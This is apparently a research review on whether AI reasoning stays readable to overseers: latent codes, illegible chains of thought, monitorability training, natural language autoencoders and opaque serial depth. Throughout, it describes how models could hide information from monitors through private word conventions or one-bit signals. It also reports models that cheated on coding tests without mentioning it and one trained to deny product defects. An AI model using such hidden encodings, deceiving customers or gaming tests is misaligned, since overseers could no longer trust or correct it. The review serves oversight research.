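DLR uses about 6.5 codes for a school maths problem, so its reasoning holds at most about 86 bits, compared with 32,768 bits for a single vector of 2,048 numbers. This restricts what the reasoning can carry, but 13.3 bits are enough to distinguish every whole number below 10,000, so a model could still pass on its answer in a form nobody recognises.

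### Decoded text and what it leaves open

Su and colleagues' models were more accurate when their reasoning started with codes. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 37.9% over seven maths benchmarks, compared with 33.4% for ordinary written reasoning, and its responses were about 10% shorter. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-2's score rose from 77.5% to 96.2% with about a fifth as many tokens.

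In the maths problems, though, most of the reasoning was still in words. When codes replaced all of it, the Llama model's average fell to 15.0%. In one printed answer, about saving for a bike, the text after the codes begins "need to calculate how much more money he needs", and all the arithmetic is in words. The codes there seem to stand for little more than the start of a sentence.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that opaque tokens may raise safety concerns, but say that their decoder mitigates them by translating codes into text. However, a ten-bit code can't specify 16 tokens of arbitrary text, and the decoder also receives a summary of the question, so some of what it writes must come from the question or from what solutions usually look like. They didn't test whether the language model uses a code in the way the decoder translates it. They looked inside the model only by examining its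 attention on two questions. It focused more on numbers and on words such as "earns" than a text-only model did, which is evidence about how it reads the question rather than what its codes mean.

DLR's decoder receives only the codes, so it can't copy numbers from the question. For a problem about two people sharing 9 pizzas with 10 slices each, the decoder wrote 10 × 9 = 90 and 90 / 2 = 45, but described the result as 45 people at a party. The codes evidently carry some specifics of the problem. Chang and colleagues regard wrong names and units as harmless. That is fair for arithmetic, but an overseer may need to know who took each action and whom it affected.

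In another example from Chang and colleagues, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to look after, and it grows 2,256,855 lemons a year that sell for $1.50 each. The question is how many years it will take to start earning money. The decoded reasoning multiplies $90 by $1.50 to get $135, then multiplies that by 12, yet the model gives the correct answer of one year. Chang and colleagues call this noise in the reconstructed numbers, but the operations are wrong too, which makes this example harder to dismiss. The decoder may have misread the codes, or the model may have reached the answer another way (one year is also an easy guess), and a reader of the decoded text couldn't tell which.

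They provide examples like these but don't measure how often the decoded reasoning is correct. Stopping after four codes lowered average accuracy by 12.4 points. This shows that the answers depend on the codes, but not that the decoder's text gives the codes' meaning correctly.

### How a code's meaning can drift

A codebook limits how much information a model can pass on, but it doesn't fix what each code means. Suppose code 17 decodes as "add" and code 58 as "subtract". If a model swapped the two everywhere, both when writing codes and when using them, its answers would stay the same, but the decoded text would be wrong at every step that used either code. Both versions of the model would get the same reward for correct answers.

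A complete swap is unlikely, because the model starts out using the codes with the meanings the encoder assigned. A smaller change is more plausible. If two codes decode to nearly the same phrase, the model could learn to use one of them only when the last step will be a division. The decoded text would look normal, but the choice between the codes would carry one bit of information that the text doesn't state.

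The training method determines whether the model is rewarded for doing this. Su and colleagues fixed the codebook, then trained the language model to imitate the encoder's codes. Like sequential training in concept bottlenecks, this did not reward new uses of the codes. DLR also begins with imitation but then adds reinforcement learning. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with much larger numbers.

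| Training | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | Tokens or codes per GSM8K problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 26.2% | 9.5% | 0 |
| Written reasoning | 81.2% | 53.4% | 127.3 |
| Codes, imitation only | 48.0% | 14.7% | 6.3 |
| Codes, with reward for correct answers | 59.6% | 16.2% | 6.6 |
| Codes, with added reward for useful decoded text | 63.3% | 18.3% | 6.5 |

The codes perform much better than no reasoning but still well below written reasoning. Limited capacity may partly explain the gap on GSM-Hard, since the number of lemons alone takes 22 bits, more than one code can hold.

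Reinforcement learning raised GSM8K accuracy by 15 points while the decoder stayed frozen. The decoder had earlier trained only on codes that the encoder assigned to reference solutions, not on codes the model produced. If the model began to use a code differently, the decoder would still translate it the old way.

The reward in the last row may counteract this. Chang and colleagues give the decoded text and the question to a frozen language model, and add 0.25 to the reward if the model answers correctly. This favours codes whose translations are still useful. But the frozen model may be able to solve the problem despite a poor translation, and a translation that only states the answer would also earn the reward. They don't report whether the decoded text became more or less accurate during reinforcement learning.

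Swapping codes would be a more direct test, but neither group tried it. Replacing a code with one that has the same translation should leave the answer unchanged, and replacing it with one that has a different translation should change the answer accordingly.

### A codebook read through soft weights

A model with a codebook doesn't necessarily reason in discrete steps. *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns 512 codebook entries, intended as reusable solution strategies, but the model receives softmax-weighted averages of transformed entries instead of a single entry. Choosing one entry would carry at most 9 bits, whereas an average of 512 entries can vary in up to 511 independent directions. These averages are soft tokens, but the entries they mix have no public meanings, unlike words.

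It is unclear what the weights depend on. The printed formula contains only learned parameters, so it gives every question the same weights, and the averages would work like a fixed prompt. But Zheng and colleagues describe weights that peak at different entries for algebra and calculus problems. If the weights vary with the question, a list of the top entries would leave out continuous values that later layers receive.

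### Written reasoning that people can't read

Words are discrete codes too, and each can carry at most about 17 bits. A written solution of 127 tokens can therefore hold up to about 2,200 bits, about 25 times as much as DLR's codes, so low capacity doesn't explain why it is readable. Written text has the advantage that people already know what the words mean, and the model learned to use them from human text before anyone rewarded its reasoning.

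Rewarding only correct answers could gradually remove this advantage. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jozdien, 2025) tested the reasoning of 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters before giving coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was much easier to read. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions and in larger models trained the same way.

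Cutting the reasoning off at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts were useful. But the cut also leaves the model with less text to work with, which could lower accuracy regardless of what the text says. The paper considers several explanations for the illegible text. It might be steganography, meaning that it secretly encodes useful information. It might consist of vestigial tokens, which training reinforced because they happened to accompany correct answers. Or it might be some other artefact of training.

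Much of R1's illegibility probably came from a bad setup by the company running the model in that experiment. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* with a different company running the model, on the same 100 science questions with three responses each. The share of highly illegible responses fell from 20.3% to zero, and the share of wrong answers fell from 40.3% to 28.8%.

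Jozdien found this convincing and accepted that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Jozdien still thinks that models benefit somewhat from illegible text, even if readable text would help them more, and that the Qwen results may depend less on the provider. The R1 results are now poor evidence that rewarding answers makes reasoning unreadable. Gibberish is also an easier problem for an overseer than a private convention in normal-looking text, because the overseer can see that something is wrong.

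### Whether weaker models can follow

Reasoning can be in good English and still skip steps that a reader needs. Overseers often plan to use small, cheap models as monitors, so Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether small models could use the reasoning of larger ones. They gave a weak model increasingly long opening sections of a strong model's reasoning and had it finish the problem each time. The weak model's average accuracy is the "transfer utility" of the reasoning. They scored 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on maths, science and logic questions.

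The full ranking is more mixed than the reported finding that the best-performing and most concise models ranked lowest. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model at 81%, came eleventh, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, came first, and DeepSeek-R1 came third. Overall, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39.

Length accounts for only part of this. The four models with the highest transfer utility also wrote the longest reasoning, but the ranking after adjusting for length still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original. A weak reader could also do well just by finding the answer in the text, but the ranking was similar when Roytburg and colleagues left out every part in which the answer had already appeared.

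Transfer utility gave some indication of how well weak monitors could check maths and logic, but was less informative for factual questions. The study covers only problems that all the large models answered correctly, so it provides little evidence about very hard problems or reasoning that leads to bad results.

### Pressure to be short and pressure to look good

A reward for correct answers doesn't directly favour any style of reasoning, but developers often add a length penalty to save compute. This encourages the model to leave out any step it can do without, including steps a monitor might need. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by training GPT-OSS-120B to give correct answers with shorter reasoning. A language model then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how complete and how understandable it was.

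After 200 training steps, the average rating had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on graduate-level science questions, by 0.24 on competition maths and by 0.09 on a broad knowledge test. These drops are small given that the reasoning on the science questions shrank from about 71 sentences to 24. DLR's codes compress reasoning in the same way, but much more.

Rewarding the reasoning text itself creates a different problem, because the model can earn the reward by changing what it writes without changing what it does. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable can teach it to hide its misbehaviour rather than stop.

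### Training reasoning to be informative

Anwar and colleagues argue that training can also improve monitorability if the reward doesn't come from a monitor. They reward reasoning for being informative about the output that follows. For each question x, the model writes n pairs of reasoning z and output o, and pair i receives

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where π is the model's probability and |oᵢ| is the length of the output. The reward is high if an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other samples' reasoning. Suppose there are four samples, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the term in brackets is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the probability is 0.8 after all four, the reasoning tells the reader nothing new about the output, and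 the reward is zero. Averaged over many samples, the bracketed term estimates I(O; Z | X), the information that the reasoning gives about the output beyond what the question gives. To concentrate on the least informative reasoning, they cap the highest quarter of the rewards.

A model could also earn this reward with a private code, such as writing "so" before every answer A and "therefore" before every answer B. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising changes from the original model in π(o | x, z), the probability of output o given input x and reasoning z. If swapping "so" for "therefore" didn't affect the original model's output, the new model would be penalised if the swap changed its output.

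Unlike a reward for correct answers, this constraint provides a fixed reference for what the text means. But that reference is how the original model uses the text, not how a human reader understands it, so the constraint would help preserve any private convention the original model already had.

The hardest test started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It passed the visible test cases without solving the tasks, and its reasoning did not mention the cheating.

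| Further training | Cheats | Solves the task | Cheating the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Reward for informative reasoning | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Same, with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the constraint, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of responses to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less often. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheating. A further experiment suggests that the model cheated less because training made it produce certain kinds of reasoning more often, and the original model could already write correct code after such reasoning.

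Another model had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects to customers. Training reduced its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of conversations about defective products and raised the share of deceptive responses that a monitor caught from 39.5% to 93.1%. On the compressed GPT-OSS model, the method recovered 56% of the lost rating on science questions while keeping 80% of the savings in length. Simply rewarding longer reasoning was competitive there, so the method's advantage is clearer in the other experiments.

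Models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor also became easier to monitor. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor used partial reasoning to predict whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the reasoning got slightly shorter. However, Anwar and colleagues found no sign that the reasoning had more influence on the outcome in these safety tests. The written plans matched the final answers more closely, which helps a monitor but doesn't show that the plans determined those answers.

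They have yet to establish whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts to evade a monitor, and extending the method to agents that act over many steps would take a lot of compute. The method also addresses only one cause of monitoring failure, missing information. The reward depends on what the model itself can predict from its reasoning, so it doesn't directly favour wording that people can follow.

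## Natural language autoencoders: text trained to reconstruct activations

Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) also rewards text for being informative, but about an activation (a vector inside a model) rather than about the model's output. One language model describes the activation in English, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The first model gets more reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation.

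Natural language autoencoders directly test whether a readable layer stays readable under optimization. The description is in ordinary language and is the second model's only information about the activation. But the reward depends on how much the text conveys about the activation, not on whether the text is true.

### From vector to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. The method has three parts:

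- The target model is the one under study. Its weights stay fixed, and the researchers record its activation h, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
- The verbalizer is a copy of the target. Its prompt contains h in place of one word embedding, and it writes a description z of fewer than 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads z and outputs an estimate of h, written AR(z).

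The verbalizer and reconstructor train together to minimise the average squared distance between the activation and the estimate:

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

The error can't be backpropagated through text, so the verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning, using −‖h − AR(z)‖² as the reward. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²], where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

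Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this objective doesn't require readable text, or even text related to what h represents. In some early runs, the score rose while the text degenerated into gibberish. They therefore train both copies, before reinforcement learning, on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. During reinforcement learning, they penalize the verbalizer for drifting from that starting point. These safeguards keep the text fluent but don't test whether it is true.

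### Paraphrase tests and invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private encodings by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against a private encoding in word choice or order, although they think enough optimization pressure would probably produce one eventually.

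These rewrites preserve the claims, so they wouldn't detect a code in the claims themselves. If a verbalizer wrote "market" whenever a text was about a forest, the French version would contain "marché", and a reconstructor that had learned this code could still use it.

Many of the claims in the explanations are false. For example, one explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. They advise readers to look for themes and for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

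In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model check each claim in NLA explanations against the text before the activation. In four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. (Some of these may be guesses about the next words, which the preceding text can't support.) When they retrained NLAs for three open models, such claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. The explanations also became more useful to a reader trying to tell closely related texts apart.

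One of their examples suggests how a false statement can help reconstruction. The source text gives a person's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the explanation contains "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both are wrong, but they resemble the real name, which may be enough to improve the reconstruction.

Michael Zhang and Alex Turner trained an NLA that started out making implausible claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal NLA but made only about a tenth as many plausible claims.

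### Flipping one claim at a time

A good reconstruction might seem to show that an explanation is faithful. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether this holds for individual claims, using a score that corrects for chance:

r = (cos − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction, measured relative to the average activation. The floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and mismatched activations. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

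For the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B, the floor (the average similarity of mismatched pairs) was −0.001, so a cosine of 0.84 rescales to 0.841 / 1.001 = 0.84. With a floor of 0.60, the same cosine would rescale to 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60.

The claim-flip test changes one claim to a false alternative and measures how far r falls. If changing "Paris" to "Rome" lowered the cosine from 0.84 to 0.83, r would fall by about 0.01. Dingeto calls a claim "grounded" if the fall exceeds a threshold such as 0.05, so the "Paris" claim would not be grounded. A grounded claim can still be false, because the test measures only whether the reconstruction depends on the claim.

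The Qwen explanations had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at the 0.05 threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the share to 4.2%. Dingeto treats these figures as lower bounds because the test isn't very sensitive. One reason may be that flipping one mention of a fact does little if the explanation repeats it elsewhere.

The general topic seems to account for most of the reconstruction score. Paraphrasing the explanation preserved 89% of the score, but masking the content words left only 4%. Simple probes could recover few specific facts from the activations, so there was often no detail for the verbalizer to report. It invented details anyway, and because they hardly affected the reconstruction, training did little to discourage them.

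### False words that carry information

Dingeto found a different problem in small models trained on template stories, where the true content is known exactly. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, in that order. The activation comes from a point after the object and before the activity, so it can't contain the activity or the ending. The table shows one explanation, which scored 0.94.

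| Item | In the story | In the explanation | Fall in r when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The one correct word hardly affected the reconstruction, but three false words affected it a lot. "Paint" had the largest effect, although the story had not yet mentioned an activity. The reconstructor must have been using the word as a sign of something else, perhaps even the name.

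Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. To check that they were private, Dingeto used a reconstructor that had never trained on this verbalizer's output. For items with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't simply due to a weaker reconstructor.

A reward for information could be expected to produce this kind of private convention. The verbalizer happens to use a false word consistently, the reconstructor learns the pattern, and the reward reinforces it. But these were toy models with small vocabularies. Denamganaï tried a similar swap on two of Anthropic's released NLAs. An outside reconstructor did as well as the original one with Qwen's explanations, but the original did better on some tests with Gemma-3-12B's, which suggests some private conventions.

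### Training the model to be decodable

Dingeto's proposed remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. During the target's training, small linear predictors try to read chosen facts from its activations, and their error becomes part of the loss:

L_total = L_language + w · L_predictors

The weight w sets how much the predictors' term counts. The predictors' targets are facts about the text, so a verbalizer and reconstructor can't do well on this term by using a private code.

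In the story models, newly trained probes could then read all the chosen facts, and new verbalizers stated them correctly almost every time, with no codes. The language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats per token. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, the cost depended on how much had to stay decodable:

| Chosen words | Added loss, in nats | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.77–0.80 |
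| 64 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

An increase in loss of 0.010 nats raises perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by about 1%, and the measured increase was within noise. For 512 words, perplexity rises by 15% to 22%, which few developers would accept.

The predictors also have to stay in use as training continues. When Dingeto kept training Pythia without them, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps. Applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

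RECAP improved the verbalizer less than it improved the probes. On Pythia, 44% of the context words the verbalizer stated were true with RECAP, compared with 6% without it. The reconstruction still depended on some false words, so the probes are the better check. In another test, Dingeto replaced true words in explanations with false ones chosen to keep r high. A probe on the RECAP model separated the false words from true ones with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model was at chance.

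RECAP covers only facts someone chose in advance. It doesn't show that the model uses the facts it stores, and altering the activation that held them barely changed the model's behaviour. A RECAP model could base its output on something else, as could the network that predicts concepts alongside its answer.

### Picking out an activation without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that an explanation is right. It divides explanations into clauses that identify a state and clauses that characterise what that state does.

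The reward does not test what a state does. Suppose an explanation links a state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the state from the first claim alone. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

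This argument is correct about what the score can prove. Denamganaï proves a related result. If a verbalizer consistently swapped the meanings of words and its reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but the text would mislead a person reading it.

The argument doesn't show that characterising clauses are usually wrong. True accounts might produce better reconstructions on average, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that those claims were all about the input text. They also note that deleting a false claim hurt reconstruction more when the claim was close to the topic, which suggests that reconstruction depends on closeness to the topic rather than truth.

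Steering experiments provide better evidence that the explanations can be right about what a state does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the explanation described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence about the state, but point out that it comes from intervening on the model, not from the reconstruction score. They suggest applying the same test to individual characterising clauses, which would be a good way to settle whether each one is right.

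Denamganaï's experiments come closest to testing their distinction. Scores are scaled so that 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. For Qwen, monitors scored 58% to 74% at identifying which conversation an activation came from. A language model reading the explanations scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it had to pick a true account from among similar false ones. When given the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%.

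Denamganaï also tested whether the explanations reveal when a hint in the prompt determined the model's answer. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them recovered little of the information. So the explanations can leave out what determined an answer even when a probe can find it in the activation.

This matters most for uses where nobody can check the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't write so. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and became less common when the team made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way, whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

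### Secret words and better rewards

NLAs can still recover information that a model does not state in its output. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested NLAs on copies of four open models that had been trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The verbalizers had been trained only on the original models, but their explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

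A verbalizer might have guessed the word from the hints, so Torrielli and colleagues also compared copies with different secrets on identical text that contained none of them. Each copy's own word appeared at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%, so the information must have come from the activations. A secret word is a favourable case because the reader only needs to identify it. The models had also learned to keep the word out of their output, not to hide it from someone reading their activations.

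NLAs have also helped with less artificial problems. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this clue to find faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

Two groups have tried to make the explanations more truthful. In September 2026, Lek and colleagues introduced Flow-NLA, which changes the reconstruction task. Under the usual reward, some useful information earns nothing. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and the text rules out up and down. The average of left and right is still zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess does not improve. Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text. Ruling out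 two directions then helps it remove the noise, so the text earns more reward.

| Unsupported or contradicted claims | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations remained about as useful for classifying the source text, but most claims were still unsupported. The reward still comes from predicting the activation.

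In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a verbalizer for Qwen3-8B that took as input activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. After 500 rounds of training, they added 50 more in which a language model also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, with little loss on other measures except the detection of concepts that the researchers had injected into the model. When they had rewarded truth throughout training, the verbalizer learned to make fewer false claims by being vague.

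They also found that more optimization can make an NLA less useful. After the first 100 rounds, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at showing how Qwen had solved maths problems and when a book was written. One variant, which received activations from 12 consecutive positions, copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. An auditor learns nothing new from copied text, even though it is readable, true and useful for reconstruction.

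### If the model had to compute through the text

In normal use, an NLA is a readout of the target model's activations. Its text is a bottleneck between the verbalizer and the reconstructor, but the target model computes its answer from the original activation, not the text. Training the NLA therefore puts no pressure on the target model to hide information.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues briefly tried replacing the activation at the end of the couplet's first line with one reconstructed from the edited "mouse" text. Claude Haiku 3.5 then consistently rhymed with "mouse", but Opus 4.6 didn't change its behaviour. Even in Haiku, later layers could still get information from the other positions, so a true bottleneck would have to replace the activation at every position in that layer.

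This would take a lot of compute, since a 1,000-token answer could require up to 500,000 tokens of explanation. The reconstructions also miss 20% to 40% of the variance, so the model would probably perform worse. They provide only a direction, because training scales every activation to the same length. In the couplet experiment, the researchers restored the original length, which is a graded value that the text doesn't contain. A strict design would need to fix the length or include it in the text.

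If nobody trained the system further, a reader would at least know that the later layers received only what was in the text. Those layers might still depend on a private meaning of the words. In Dingeto's story example, a model could continue correctly from a description that mentioned a market and a mirror, as long as the reconstructor turned those words into the right vector.

Training the whole system for better answers would reward the verbalizer for any wording that helped the later layers, as in a jointly trained concept model. The readout avoids this pressure. The text could also carry a lot of information, since 150 tokens can hold up to about 2,500 bits. The penalty for drifting from the starting style would discourage unusual text, but the reward for correct answers could outweigh it, and fluent false claims might incur little penalty. The benefit would be that an overseer could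 change a word in the text and see whether the answer changed as the word's ordinary meaning implies.

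## Opaque serial depth: deciding when a bottleneck counts as readable

If a model computed through text like this, its designers could argue that every long chain of reasoning passes through a layer people can read. Opaque serial depth quantifies that argument as the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a readable layer. The result depends on which layers count as readable, and the two main papers on the measure use different criteria.

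### Counting steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined the measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They describe a network as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations that feed into one another. Combining two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, counts as one step, and so does applying a function to a single number. The depth of a network that computes a function f is

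Depth(f) = min_C max_P length(P)

where C is any circuit that computes f, and P is any path through C from input to output. Depth is therefore the longest path in the shallowest circuit. A limit on the circuit's size rules out giant lookup tables, which would make every network seem shallow. For opaque serial depth, the count restarts at every point marked as readable, and the result is the longest stretch between such points.

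Operations that run side by side don't lengthen a path, so a wide network isn't necessarily deep. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

- The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and an activation function.
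- The second takes 4 steps, because it also needs two rounds of addition.
- The output takes 3 steps, a multiplication and two rounds of addition.

The depth is at most 9, although the network performs many more operations than that.

Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so researchers count the steps in one circuit that works, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model with 26 layers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a bound of 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. This comes to 4,490 at the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gets 1,954 for the same model, partly because it counts any function of two 32-bit values as one step. The depths of two models are therefore comparable only if they are counted by the same rules.

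### One model, three ways to reason

Suppose Gemma 3 1B reasons for 1,000 steps, and we use the DeepMind counting rules throughout.

| What passes between steps | Does it count as readable? | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Written tokens | Yes | 4,490 |
| Hidden states | No | about 4.5 million |
| Soft tokens | Yes | about 4,500 |
| Soft tokens | No | about 4.5 million |

The count restarts at each written token, so writing more doesn't increase the depth. If the model passes hidden states forward instead, the 1,000 passes form a single chain. The last two rows describe the same computation, and their depths differ a thousandfold only because the bottleneck is labeled readable in one and not in the other.

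A jump of this size would stand out against the growth in depth of ordinary designs, which Redwood Research estimates at only about 22% a year on current trends. Smaller differences can be misleading. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, gets 12,200 steps of depth from a repeated normalisation that handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research regard this as a flaw in their definition, since such an operation can't do dangerous reasoning.

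### Which states count

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the choice of readable points to whoever uses the measure. They suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, or looking at what training optimised it to do. Sheffield and colleagues use a fixed rule with four conditions:

- The model learned to produce these outputs from material people understand, such as text, code or images.
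- The outputs contain only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few special markers with fixed meanings.
- Developers haven't changed the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.
- Training hasn't sent an error signal back through the tokens.

The two approaches give different verdicts on several designs.

| State passed between steps | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
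|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning after reinforcement learning | Probably readable now, but much more training could change this | Readable, even if it becomes garbled |
| Soft tokens | Readable | Not readable |
| Average of several sampled tokens | Not discussed | Not readable |
| New discrete codes | Not discussed | Not readable |
| Text diffusion that passes on only tokens | Readable | Readable |
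| Hidden states | Depends on training, but treated as unreadable in their calculations | Not readable |
| Text trained to reconstruct activations | Not discussed | Not readable |

Training can also compress reasoning without adding any new kind of state, by teaching a model to do in one pass several steps it used to write out. The reader can then no longer see those steps, but Sheffield and colleagues count no extra depth because the pass hasn't become longer.

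People disagree about soft tokens partly because they are discussing different models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call soft tokens readable because they are still based on tokens and "the training is unchanged". The training is unchanged in the original Soft Thinking, but not in Latent-SFT or the models that researchers later trained to reason with mixtures. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues' finding that only a few reasoning paths matter in practice, but that finding also comes from models that hadn't been trained on soft tokens. Their argument therefore doesn't justify calling a trained soft layer readable.

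The stricter rule is a safer default for those models, but it depends on where a layer came from, not on whether anyone can read it. Under this rule, Coconut's latents count as opaque even on arithmetic, where people could often decode them, and gibberish counts as readable if its tokens are ordinary. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want companies to be able to calculate the depth before training a model.

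Even a readable state may not explain the next one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text diffusion model that writes "The answer is 8" and then changes it to "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

### How one leaked bit restarts the count

The measure treats every layer as either readable or not, so a layer that carries a little hidden information resets the count just as a fully readable one does. Suppose a model has to track whether a switch is on or off through 1,000 instructions. At each step it writes "therefore" if the switch is on and "so" if it is off, and the next step uses that word to work out the new state. The model has done 1,000 serial steps of reasoning that a reader who doesn't know the code would miss, but its opaque serial depth is still 4,490. With ten hidden bits per step, it could track any number from 0 to 1,023 in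 the same way.

A small leak can therefore support a very long hidden calculation, as long as the calculation needs little memory. A designer who is unsure about a layer could report two depths, one that counts it as readable and one that doesn't. For soft tokens in the example above, these would be 4,500 and 4.5 million, and readers would know that the lower figure depends on evidence that the layer is readable.

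### What flows around written tokens

Even with ordinary text, later positions can also use earlier internal vectors through attention. Information can only move up the layers this way, so the number of layers limits the length of an unread chain, however many positions it crosses. Many such chains can still run in parallel.

For example, suppose a model has to decide whether any two of eight numbers add up to 100. There are 28 pairs, so the model could write 28 full stops, check a different pair at each one, and combine the results at the next position. This might take only a few layers, so it wouldn't break the depth limit, but a reader would see only full stops. Extra full stops would help much less if each check needed the result of the previous one.

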